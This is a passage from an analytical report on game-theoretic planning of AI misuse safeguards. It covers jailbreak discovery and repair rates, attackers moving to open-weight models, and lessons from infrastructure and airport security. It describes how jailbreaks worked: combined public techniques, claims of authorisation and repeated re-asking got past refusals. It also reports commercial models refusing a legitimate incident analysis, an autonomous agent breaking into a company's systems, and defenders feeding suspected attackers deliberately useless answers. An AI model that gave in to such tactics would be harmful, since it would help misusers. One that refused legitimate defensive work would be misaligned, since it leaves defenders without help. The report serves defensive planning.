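where n is the number of combinations and b is the budget, measured in combinations that the defender could protect completely. The trouble is that n grows quickly. Ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing carries over. The general version of the game has a term for transfer, so it is possible to check. Suppose the budget is 10, and each unit spent on one combination also gives every other combination 5 percent as much protection:

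| Skills combined, out of ten | Combinations | Attacker's success without transfer | With 5 percent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

Without transfer, the defence fails completely as the number of combinations grows, but with 5 percent transfer the attacker's success stays below 0.5 however many combinations there are. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that answers may become less useful as attackers add more disguises, which the simple version leaves out.

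Real AI models seem to differ greatly in this respect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them used combinations of simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. They also argue that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A planner should therefore ask how many untested variations any repair stops, because both models depend more on that number than on the size of the budget.

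Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker instead. The defender pretends to be weak against one combination and concentrates its real protection there. For instance, it might accept the request but return a harmless, uninformative answer. In their model, this removes the attacker's advantage from having many combinations. The deception works only while the attacker believes it, much as the hidden sensors at Yuma worked only until infiltrators learned about them. An honest user whose request looked suspicious might also get a useless answer without knowing it.

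### Paying to find and paying to fix

The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper asks how much a developer should spend. They treat each weakness as a race. The developer first commits to two rates: m, at which it finds and closes weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and μ, at which it repairs them after an attacker has got in. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a level of search effort a. Each unit of effort finds weaknesses at rate r, so the attacker wins the race with probability

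ra / (ra + m)

A successful attacker gains v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average. Each unit of effort costs c, paid in advance. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

(v / μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

and the most profitable effort is

a = (1 / r) × (√(vrm / (cμ)) − m)

or zero if this is negative. At that effort, the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ / (vr/c)). The attacker gives up once

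mμ ≥ vr / c

The two rates multiply because a quick repair makes winning the race less valuable, while quick discovery makes winning less likely.

Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $25,000 a month to an attacker, a unit of effort costs $1,000, and each unit finds one weakness a month on average. The threshold vr/c is then 25. A rate of 4 a month means an average wait of about a week, and a rate of 6.25 means about five days.

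| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise | Expected days compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 18 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attackers put in more effort when a weak defence improves and less when a good one does, as in the earlier example where they adjust their spending. Starting from rates of 4 and 1, quadrupling either rate cuts the chance of compromise from 0.6 to 0.2. But faster repair also ends each compromise sooner, so the expected time compromised falls to 1.5 days instead of 6.

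Deterrence isn't always worth its price. Suppose each month of compromise costs the developer $100,000, and it starts with rates of 4 and 1. If it can improve only discovery, the best choice falls into one of three regimes, depending on the price of each extra unit of m:

| Price per unit | Best discovery rate | Spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 or more | 4 (buy nothing) | $0 | $60,000 |
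| $2,000 to $5,000, for example $2,500 | 16 (buy some) | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| $2,000 or less, for example $1,500 | 25 (deter) | $31,500 | $0 |

At $2,500 a unit, full deterrence would cost $52,500, slightly more than the $50,000 total for buying some protection and accepting the remaining loss.

The best plan changes if the developer can also buy faster repair. If each unit of μ costs $3,750, compared with $2,500 for each unit of discovery, the best plan is to leave discovery at 4 and raise repair from 1 to 4. This costs $11,250 and leaves an expected loss of $5,000, for a total of $16,250. Repair is the better buy because harm in the model accrues by the month and repair initially took a whole month.

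Majumdar and Chavan prove their theoretical results and confirm them with simulations of the random waiting times, but they describe their numbers as illustrative, and none of the rates come from field data. Their game also covers only one weakness and one commitment by each side. They name a repeated game, with uncertain abilities and repairs that don't always last, as future work.

For a safeguard planner, the largest omission is the developer's ability to make weaknesses harder to find, as filters and refusals do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.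 In the worked example, making weaknesses a hundred times as expensive to find would lower the threshold from 25 to 0.25, so a developer with rates of only 1 and 1 would deter the attacker. Good filters can thus make up for slow repair, at least against attackers who take cost into account.

### When detection gets no money

A result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) seems to contradict this enthusiasm for repair. In the paper, which is about AI agents that handle payments and trades, a defender divides a budget between detection (noticing and responding to attacks) and prevention (removing a dangerous option in advance, for example by taking away an agent's authority to make certain payments). Nagaraj and Lee prove that the defender should spend nothing on detection once attackers' capability exceeds a certain level.

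The argument begins with an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel that detection covers and one that it can't cover, where the harm is irreversible. More detection makes the covered channel less rewarding, so the attacker shifts effort to the other. In a numerical example, the share of effort on the undetectable channel rises from 14 percent with no detection to 99.8 percent with heavy detection, and harm through that channel rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's units.

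In the budget problem, let D be spending on detection and P spending on prevention, with D + P = 1. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values, the total risk is

e^(−D) + λ(1 + D) × e^(−2P)

where λ is the attacker's capability. The first term is the reversible harm, which detection reduces. The second is the irreversible harm, which prevention reduces and detection makes worse by diverting attackers towards it. When λ is 1, the best plan spends about a quarter of the budget on detection. The share falls as λ rises and reaches zero at e²/3, or about 2.463. Beyond that point, any money moved from prevention to detection raises the total risk.

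Diverted attackers only partly explain the threshold. Removing the factor (1 + D), so that detection diverts nobody, still leaves a threshold of about 3.69, because spending on detection takes money away from the only thing that reduces irreversible harm. Doubling the budget raises the threshold from 2.46 to 18.2, so a richer defender should keep paying for detection against much more capable attackers. The formula supports a claim about priorities when money is short, but it gives no reason to think that any real developer has passed the threshold.

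The two budget results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about when harm happens. Majumdar and Chavan assume that harm builds up for as long as a weakness stays open, so a faster repair always prevents some of it. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the worst harm is complete the moment it occurs, so nothing done afterwards can reduce it. The two models also differ in how attackers behave. In one, each unit of effort reduces the attacker's net gain, so the attacker can be deterred, while in the other the attacker has a fixed amount of effort to use and can only be diverted.

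The two models' terms don't match either. Discovery in the first model includes finding a weakness before anyone exploits it, which in the second is closer to prevention than to detection.

Each assumption fits some kinds of misuse. A criminal who uses a model to break into companies over several weeks loses something each time the developer closes an account, so repair speed matters. Someone who has obtained a missing step for making a weapon keeps it even if the developer bans them the next day. For that second kind of harm, a developer should give priority to safeguards that act before the answer leaves the system, including input and output filters. These resemble the checks before settlement that Nagaraj and Lee count as structural controls on payments. Their theorem is an argument against relying on monitoring after the answer has gone out, but it undervalues that monitoring for a developer.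 What reviewers learn from one campaign can help the developer block the next attacker, and the formula doesn't include that benefit.

Nagaraj and Lee add that prevention lasts, whereas detection has to keep pace with improving attackers. Prevention lasts when the defender removes an option completely, but refusal training is less lasting because a developer has to repeat it for every new model.

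### How fast developers find and fix failures

More has been published about how long attackers need to find weaknesses than about how long developers need to repair them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes universal jailbreaks in every system tested, though finding them took increasing amounts of expert time for certain models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. Davies attributed such gains to engineering investment, having found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks. In the race model, these figures describe r, the attacker's rate of finding weaknesses. No developer appears to publish equivalent figures for m.

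The one well-dated case of repair began in June 2026, when Amazon researchers found a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The discovery led the US government to impose export controls, and access to the model stopped. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that the model had returned with the new classifier against the technique. The repair therefore took less than a month, in line with the month that Clymer and colleagues allowed in their safety case. But Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, and nobody could exploit the weakness while the model was switched off.

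Other reports may get a slower response, or none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but found that developers set their own timetables and don't promise to act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this.

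Ordinary software has much better records of how long repairs take. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing research on software vulnerabilities, examined 1,417 advisories from a programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a reported flaw. The median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, which suggests that vendors work to the deadline. Google's Chrome browser was faster, with medians in 2026 of 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for those that named an AI system as the finder. But most flaws reported in bulk remained unfixed. Finding more weaknesses doesn't help if the repair team has no spare capacity. The race model leaves out this limit because it lets the developer buy the discovery rate and the repair rate separately.

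A developer can retrain a classifier without waiting for millions of customers to install an update, so its repairs could well be faster than software patches. Outsiders can't check, because the confidentiality agreements in the main reward programmes cover even jailbreaks that the developer has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish how long jailbreaks take to fix in each model, which would give planners their first public estimate of μ.

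## Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who wants to black out a city has to attack the grid that supplies it, but someone who wants help writing malware can try another company's chatbot or download an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. The route model has so far left out the attacker's outside option, which is what the attacker can achieve without a given developer's model.

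### What the third unit buys

In the safeguard example, the outside option works like a fourth route on which every multiplier is 1, because nothing the developer buys makes it harder. Suppose it gives an attacker a 0.10 chance of success. A developer with two units to spend can ignore it, because attackers still have a better chance, 0.12, against the filter and monitoring. Adding account controls would lower that chance to 0.063, but attackers would then switch to the outside option, so their best chance would fall only to 0.10.

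Let z be the worst-case value of the developer's plan and u the outside option. The chance of harm anywhere in the world is the larger of z and u. The chance of harm through this developer's model is z if z is larger than u, and zero otherwise.

| Units | Best plan | Worst case if attackers can't leave | Harm in the world | Harm through this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
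| 1 | Refusals | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Filter and monitoring | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Filter, monitoring and account controls | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | All four | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0 |

A developer's budget can depend on which of the last two columns it uses. Suppose a successful attack does $10 million of damage and each unit costs $500,000. The third unit prevents $1.2 million of expected damage through the developer's own model, so a developer that counts only that damage should buy it. But the unit prevents only $200,000 of expected damage overall, because most of the damage moves elsewhere. A developer that counts all damage should stop at two units and spend the money on something else.

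The outside option can also change which plan the developer should choose. If it were 0.17, refusals and account controls (0.168) would protect the world as well as the filter and monitoring do, so the developer could pick whichever pair bothered honest users less.

### From hijackings to kidnappings

The classic evidence that attackers switch comes from airports. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on international attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found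 that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

The detectors may still have reduced harm, since a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than a hijacked airliner. But the substitute can be worse. The NSF, the US science funding agency, reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the harm to people was greater. A planner therefore needs to know how much damage the substitute does as well as how many attackers switch to it.

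Enders and Sandler also found complements, types of attack that tend to rise and fall together. A defence against one can also reduce the other.

### Misusers who change models

Threat reports show AI misusers switching too, but none gives a rate to compare with the one-for-one figure for hijackings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also described wider operations that ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines.

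The refusal seems to have delayed this attacker by two weeks at most. The campaign had little effect (the most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views), but we cannot tell whether it would have done better with a plan from ChatGPT.

Logs from attackers' own computers give a wider view, because they cover several companies' tools. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed such logs for the security company Cisco Talos. One attacker abandoned a model with safeguards for an uncensored version, which completed the task. Most attackers didn't need to switch models, because telling the model they were allowed to do something was usually enough to get its help. In the example's terms, they stayed because z was still above u.

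Stronger safeguards may be starting to push criminals towards other models. IT Brief UK reports that the security company ReliaQuest found repeated complaints on criminal forums that safeguards interrupt work, and a shift in preference towards open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. The shift may be far from complete, since an expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require considerable expertise and computing power.

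Some attackers use several models together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was finding more such cases. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes one of them, in which a group of accounts used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. The two models were complements for that group, so a safeguard on ChatGPT might also have made DeepSeek less useful.

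The outside option is sometimes another developer's closed model. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial models. Anthropic describes a group that tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys for several providers. An attacker with such keys can switch providers as soon as one blocks a request.

All the developers' reports probably undercount attackers who have left for good. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid being watched. OpenAI would not have learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead if the user had not come back.

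### How far behind the alternatives are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a score that closed models reached 93 days earlier. In May, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another open model. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared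 results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

A lag measures how long attackers must wait for today's best capabilities, but many attackers don't need the best. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who needs only such exploits already has a good outside option.

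For attackers who need the best model, the value of the outside option starts low and rises when open models catch up. Suppose in the example that this value is zero when the developer launches its model and jumps to 0.10 at the end of the lag. The third unit prevents $570,000 of expected damage in the world before the jump and only $200,000 afterwards. If the attack is equally likely to come in any month of the model's first year, a six-month lag gives an average of $385,000. The unit would be worth its $500,000 price only if the lag lasted almost ten months or more.

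That calculation leaves out how potential victims use the time. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. The window doesn't reopen, because a developer that has released a model's weights can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

### Several developers and one attacker

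When attackers can choose among developers, the harm depends on the least protected one. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *INTERPOL's surveillance network in curbing transnational terrorism* (2014) applies the term to border checks, because terrorists will look for the countries that are easiest to pass through.

Suppose two developers face the same three routes and the same prices as before, and there are no open-weight models. Attackers go to whichever developer is easier to exploit and split evenly if both are equally easy. If each developer buys one unit, attackers succeed with probability 0.24. If one developer moves to the best two-unit plan, attackers use the other developer and their chance of success stays the same. If both move, they spend another $1 million in total and prevent $1.2 million of damage. A developer that cares about harm in the world should therefore buy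 the second unit only if it expects its rival to do the same. Both can remain at one unit each, or even at none.

If each developer instead cares only about harm through its own models, it has a reason to outspend its rival, because every attacker goes to the developer that is even slightly less safe. This continues until both have bought three units. The third pair of units costs $1 million and reduces total damage by only $570,000. This assumes that each developer counts the full damage done through its models. If lawsuits and lost customers made it bear only a tenth of that damage, neither would buy any units.

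The cheapest outcome overall is two units each. A common minimum standard at that level would help developers stuck below it but wouldn't stop a race above it. It would also have to cover the weakest developers, and current arrangements may not. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework that reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

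Someone also has to check whether standards are met. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* criticizes developers for measuring safety privately, against their own standards. It proposes public safety benchmarks, pre-release tests of how easily an open model's refusals can be removed, and obligations on companies that host models for others. Past counterterrorism agreements show why promises may not be enough. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism, and noted that governments have incentives to go back on joint efforts.

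Sharing intelligence makes the attackers' outside option worse. Suppose the 0.10 in the first example came from a rival's chatbot, and the developer told the rival about every attacker it banned. If that halved the attackers' chance of success there to 0.05, they would no longer gain by leaving. The third unit would again reduce their best chance to 0.063, so it would be worth adding. Anthropic already passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate, and OpenAI has confirmed that it disrupted an actor Anthropic had also flagged. But a shared list of banned users doesn't stop someone from running an open-weight model at home. Sharing also helps only if recipients use the information, and some countries connected to INTERPOL's shared database did not use it.

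### What attackers lose by leaving

The outside option is easy to overestimate, because an attacker who leaves usually gives something up. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a closed model can add to an attacker's abilities even when open models are equally capable. The closed model may run on faster hardware, come with better tools, or be stronger at one step of the task. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, though they worry about highly motivated attackers who have both.

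The loss is smaller for experts. Lawfare reports that open models speed up skilled hackers' work, although attackers can't simply ask such a model to run a whole campaign. Price doesn't keep people on closed models. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards also barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

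A planner can include these differences by giving attackers different outside options. Suppose some can reach 0.10 elsewhere, while the rest lack the skill to achieve anything without the developer's model. The third unit prevents $200,000 of damage against an attacker in the first group and $570,000 against one in the second, so it is worth $500,000 if at least 81 percent of attackers are in the second group. That condition might well hold for a developer worried mainly about amateurs, but almost certainly not for one worried about foreign intelligence services.

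Honest users can also lose something when safeguards push them to another model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, responded in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of its systems. Its response team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, with a copy of GLM-5.2 that it ran itself. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a vetted model of their own ready for work that hosted models reject.

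## Whether such models have improved real defences

The comparisons of safeguard plans so far have all been calculations. Infrastructure planners, airport police and computer security researchers have used similar models on real systems, and their experience is the best available evidence on whether the calculations lead to better protection. They have shown that organisations can build and use the models, but have produced very little direct evidence that attacks became rarer or less harmful.

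### Red teams with public data

Students at the Naval Postgraduate School play the attacker in red-team exercises. They collect public data on a real infrastructure system, build a two- or three-stage model of it, and use the model to find weak points or plan a defence. Brown and colleagues drew on many such exercises in 2006, and by 2011 Alderson and colleagues had counted more than 150 that used attacker-defender models.

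The count shows that outsiders can build these models from public information, but not how many owners changed their defences afterwards or how much damage those changes would prevent. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because private companies have little reason to publish their weak points, and they own or run roughly 85 percent of critical infrastructure in the United States, according to a government figure that Alderson and colleagues cite.

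There was much less experience with the full three-stage game. In 2011 Alderson and colleagues knew of published results for only one realistically modelled system, an electric power grid, and the paper reporting them didn't fully explain its method. Most of the early practical experience was therefore in finding the worst attack, which is only part of deciding how to spend a budget.

### Models that leave out the physics

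Alderson and colleagues also complained that many researchers make claims about real systems using untested, simplified models. Several papers on power grids essentially ignore the physics of alternating current. Others assess the resilience of the internet without checking their claims against a standard network simulator or an experiment on a real network. "These surrogate models might be useful, but we do not know," the group wrote. Their 2015 paper cites a study by Hines and colleagues, who found that judging a power network's weak points only from how it is connected can be misleading.

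Alderson and colleagues' remedy is to borrow the model that the industry already uses. Power engineers have standard models that calculate how current flows and how much demand the grid can meet. In such cases, Alderson and colleagues consider validation "essentially automatic" because the industry has already done it. They report that one such model, which researchers have used to study attacks, has passed validation as a realistic representation of the grid.

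This is a good argument for trusting the third stage of a power-grid model, but it doesn't extend to the second. An accurate power-flow model shows what happens if someone cuts four particular lines, but not whether a real attacker would choose those four or manage to cut them.

The method also needs an unambiguous measure of how well the system is working. The 2015 paper acknowledges that national security problems often lack one. AI misuse lacks one too, and there is no industry-standard model of how a chatbot's safeguards work together. By the group's own standard, the route model in the safeguard example is an untested stand-in.

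### An originator's doubts

Alderson, who helped develop these methods, has since become much more critical of what modelling has achieved. In *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure*, a talk to infrastructure planners, Alderson (2024) described the premise behind a decade of American research, which was that resilience would follow if researchers mapped infrastructure systems and their dependencies, modelled how they operate, and found and fixed the vulnerabilities. Alderson concluded, "This Is Not Working!!" Five months later, in *Resilience in Infrastructure Systems*, Alderson (2025) added that "we seem to be falling farther behind".

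The main objection is that nobody knows a whole system. Some dependencies stay hidden until something fails, and the model becomes outdated as the system changes. Optimization can make this worse by removing slack that would have helped in an unexpected crisis. Alderson also names two pitfalls of worst-case analysis. The operator's usual measure of cost is often inadequate, and the analysis leaves out less severe failures.

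The talk uses the example of the US Virgin Islands, where two category 5 hurricanes struck in September 2017. The federal emergency agency asked the Naval Postgraduate School for help, and between 2018 and 2021 the school's researchers worked on models of power, water and roads on St. Croix. The power model calculates which customers to disconnect so that critical ones keep their supply. Stronger power poles and repair crews that can deploy quickly also help with the next storm, but Alderson expects surprises even on islands that prepare this way.

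Alderson therefore wants planners to build adaptive capacity, the ability to deal with challenges that nobody can fully specify in advance. This depends on what people can do as well as what they own. For example, an emergency generator doesn't help someone who has no fuel or doesn't know how to run it.

These talks use examples and argument but don't compare places that used the models with places that didn't. They also don't reject worst-case analysis. Alderson includes it with reliability, risk and safety analysis as one of four ways to look for vulnerabilities, and warns against relying on only one.

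Stale models are probably a worse problem for AI developers, whose systems change faster than a power grid. As a precaution, developers could keep some staff and computing power free for attacks that aren't on the list. The three-stage game undervalues such a reserve because it counts only improvements in the outcome of listed attacks.

### Airports, flights and harbours

Security games, in which a defender commits to random patrols that an attacker can study, have a clearer record of practical use. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols, as Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The US air marshals use a similar program called IRIS. The Coast Guard was still testing its own similar program, PROTECT, in the port of New York when it published *Resource Allocation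 Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012).

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, collected the evidence on ARMOR, which some of them had helped to develop. In their calculations, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams on a schedule that treated all terminals alike. This result assumes that attackers choose perfectly and assign targets the same values used in the model, which came from interviews with experts. Quadrupling the police's loss from a successful attack barely changed the checkpoint schedules, but Taylor and colleagues warn that other errors in the values could change them a great deal.

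They also tested human opponents in a laboratory game about pirates and treasure, paying players according to how well they did. Some players could see the defence perfectly, while others couldn't see it at all. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition tested. These experiments are better evidence than the calculations because the players made their own choices, although paid volunteers may not behave like terrorists. *Security Applications* (2009), an overview of these deployments, calls laboratory experiments somewhat unsatisfying because they leave out features of the real problem.

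Evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven checkpoint stops, which led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. Interpreting it requires knowing how many cars the police stopped and how many guns they would have found with a different schedule. Security officials and outside experts praised the system, and its users chose not to override the schedules, but neither fact measures how much safer the airport became.

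Even a clear improvement in security at the airport couldn't be credited to the ARMOR software alone, because other things changed too. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and followed a fixed sequence that an observer could learn. Afterwards they moved checkpoints during the day and, because their budget had grown, ran several.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have happened. Suppose a program halves the yearly chance of a serious attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of going ten years without one rises only from 82 to 90 percent, so a decade without a serious attack is weak evidence that the program worked. Taylor and colleagues write that turning the program on and off to compare results would be impractical at best and unethical at worst.

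Kim and colleagues credit these deployments with saving the US government more than $100 million. The studies they cite are benefit-cost analyses. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, give the following estimates in 2017 dollars:

| Program | User | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Air marshals | $1.75 million | $530 million | 304 |
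| PROTECT | Coast Guard | $0.71 million | $36 million | 51 |
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport | $1.06 million | $29 million | 28 |

Almost 90 percent of the total comes from IRIS. Much of the benefit in such studies is the estimated value of extra security rather than money an agency saved. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, studied the airport patrols and the air marshals. They could value a relative improvement in security without knowing the absolute level, but only by assuming rationality, and they reported large uncertainties about how much the risk fell.

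Estimates of net benefit can span a very wide range. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020) puts the combined net benefit of ten Coast Guard research products at $385 million, with a 5th percentile of $54 million and a 95th percentile of $877 million. The 95th percentile is about sixteen times the 5th, and the range reflects only the uncertainties that the analysts included.

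The evaluators weren't fully independent either. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues work at CREATE, a research centre that the US Department of Homeland Security helped to establish. According to Defense Media Network, the centre had also worked with police on the Los Angeles system. Its analysts found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 homeland security projects they selected, though this may partly reflect which projects they chose. They acknowledge the main difficulty, describing estimating performance before the new tool was introduced as both challenging and indispensable.

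Carefully calculated random patrol schedules are cheap and probably better than fixed or uniformly random ones. But these programs have no response stage, so their success doesn't show that adding one leads to better spending.

### Choosing controls on an attack graph

The work most similar to the safeguard example comes from computer security. An attack graph maps the steps an intruder could take to reach a target, such as stealing a password and then using it to open a database. Each security control makes certain steps harder. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) measure a plan by the chance of success on the attacker's best remaining path.

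This is the same two-stage game as the route model without a response. A solver that Malacaria and two colleagues published in 2019 uses the logarithms and duality described earlier. It typically finds the best set of controls for a 20,000-node graph in under four minutes.

The inputs are much less impressive. Malacaria and Zhang built seven graphs, with 6 to 30 nodes, from documented types of attack such as ransomware and the theft of payment-card data. They rated each control's effectiveness, and the confidence in that estimate, as high, medium or low. Without controls, every step of an attack is certain to succeed. A control rated high on both multiplies the attacker's chance at a step by 0.1, and one rated low on both multiplies it by 0.9.

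Malacaria and Zhang acknowledge that the true effects can't be observed, so nobody can directly check the "optimal" plan against real outcomes. They cite earlier work in which using ranges instead of single numbers produced similar risk rankings. That is reassuring about the choice between the two, but both could be wrong about how well a control works.

### Language models as security planners

Because security experts are scarce and expensive, Malacaria and Zhang also tested whether language models could choose the controls. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the seven graphs with up to four budgets for each, making 27 problems. They provided the ratings in words, without the numbers the solver used. They compared the models' choices with the solver's plan, two simple rules and a deliberately poor plan.

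Models from the same four families then rated all the plans without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent), the average ratings were:

| Source of the plan | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Solver | 4.82 |
| Gemini | 4.63 |
| Grok | 4.56 |
| ChatGPT | 4.51 |
| Claude | 4.29 |
| Rule: controls that cover the most steps first | 3.91 |
| Rule: most effective controls first | 3.55 |
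| Deliberately poor plan | 1.76 |

The language models' plans were close to the best possible on the smaller graphs and further from it on the larger ones. The ratings were less reliable than the plans. Among the four models, Claude's plans had the lowest calculated risk but received the lowest ratings. The correlation between low risk and high ratings fell from 0.87 on the smallest graph to 0.27 on the largest.

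Labels strongly affected the ratings. When Malacaria and Zhang called the deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. In a version that asked for numerical scores and didn't mention risk reduction, the mislabelled plan beat the real optimum in 71 percent of comparisons. Without the graph and the names of the controls, the raters gave their highest ratings to the rule of buying the most effective controls first, regardless of where they are needed.

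The models did better when asked to write a solver. On 36 randomly generated graphs with 10 to 90 nodes, every run that finished within the 25-minute limit found the best plan. ChatGPT's program ran out of time once and Gemini's seven times. On large graphs, the fastest of the four programs took about eight times as long as the purpose-built solver, which hardly matters for a plan that a developer makes a few times a year.

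OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Two precautions are still easy to take. A developer that uses AI for planning can ask it to write and run a solver, and can hide the names of the plans before asking it to compare them, though neither step corrects a poor estimate of what each safeguard stops.

### Trials that could test a safeguard model

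Work on AI safeguards is at an earlier stage than work in any of these fields. Kim and colleagues propose several security games but solve none, and they call for testbeds that resemble real AI systems. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues connects bypassed safeguards to harm, but only for a hypothetical developer.

A developer could start by testing whether the game ranks plans correctly. It would measure each safeguard separately, use the game to predict the results of several plans, and set up those plans on test copies of its system. It would then randomly assign skilled testers to the copies, give them equal time, and let them choose their own routes. One plan should come from a rule of thumb, such as spending the whole budget on the worst known route. If the game's plan did no better than the rule of thumb, the extra effort of modelling would be hard to justify.

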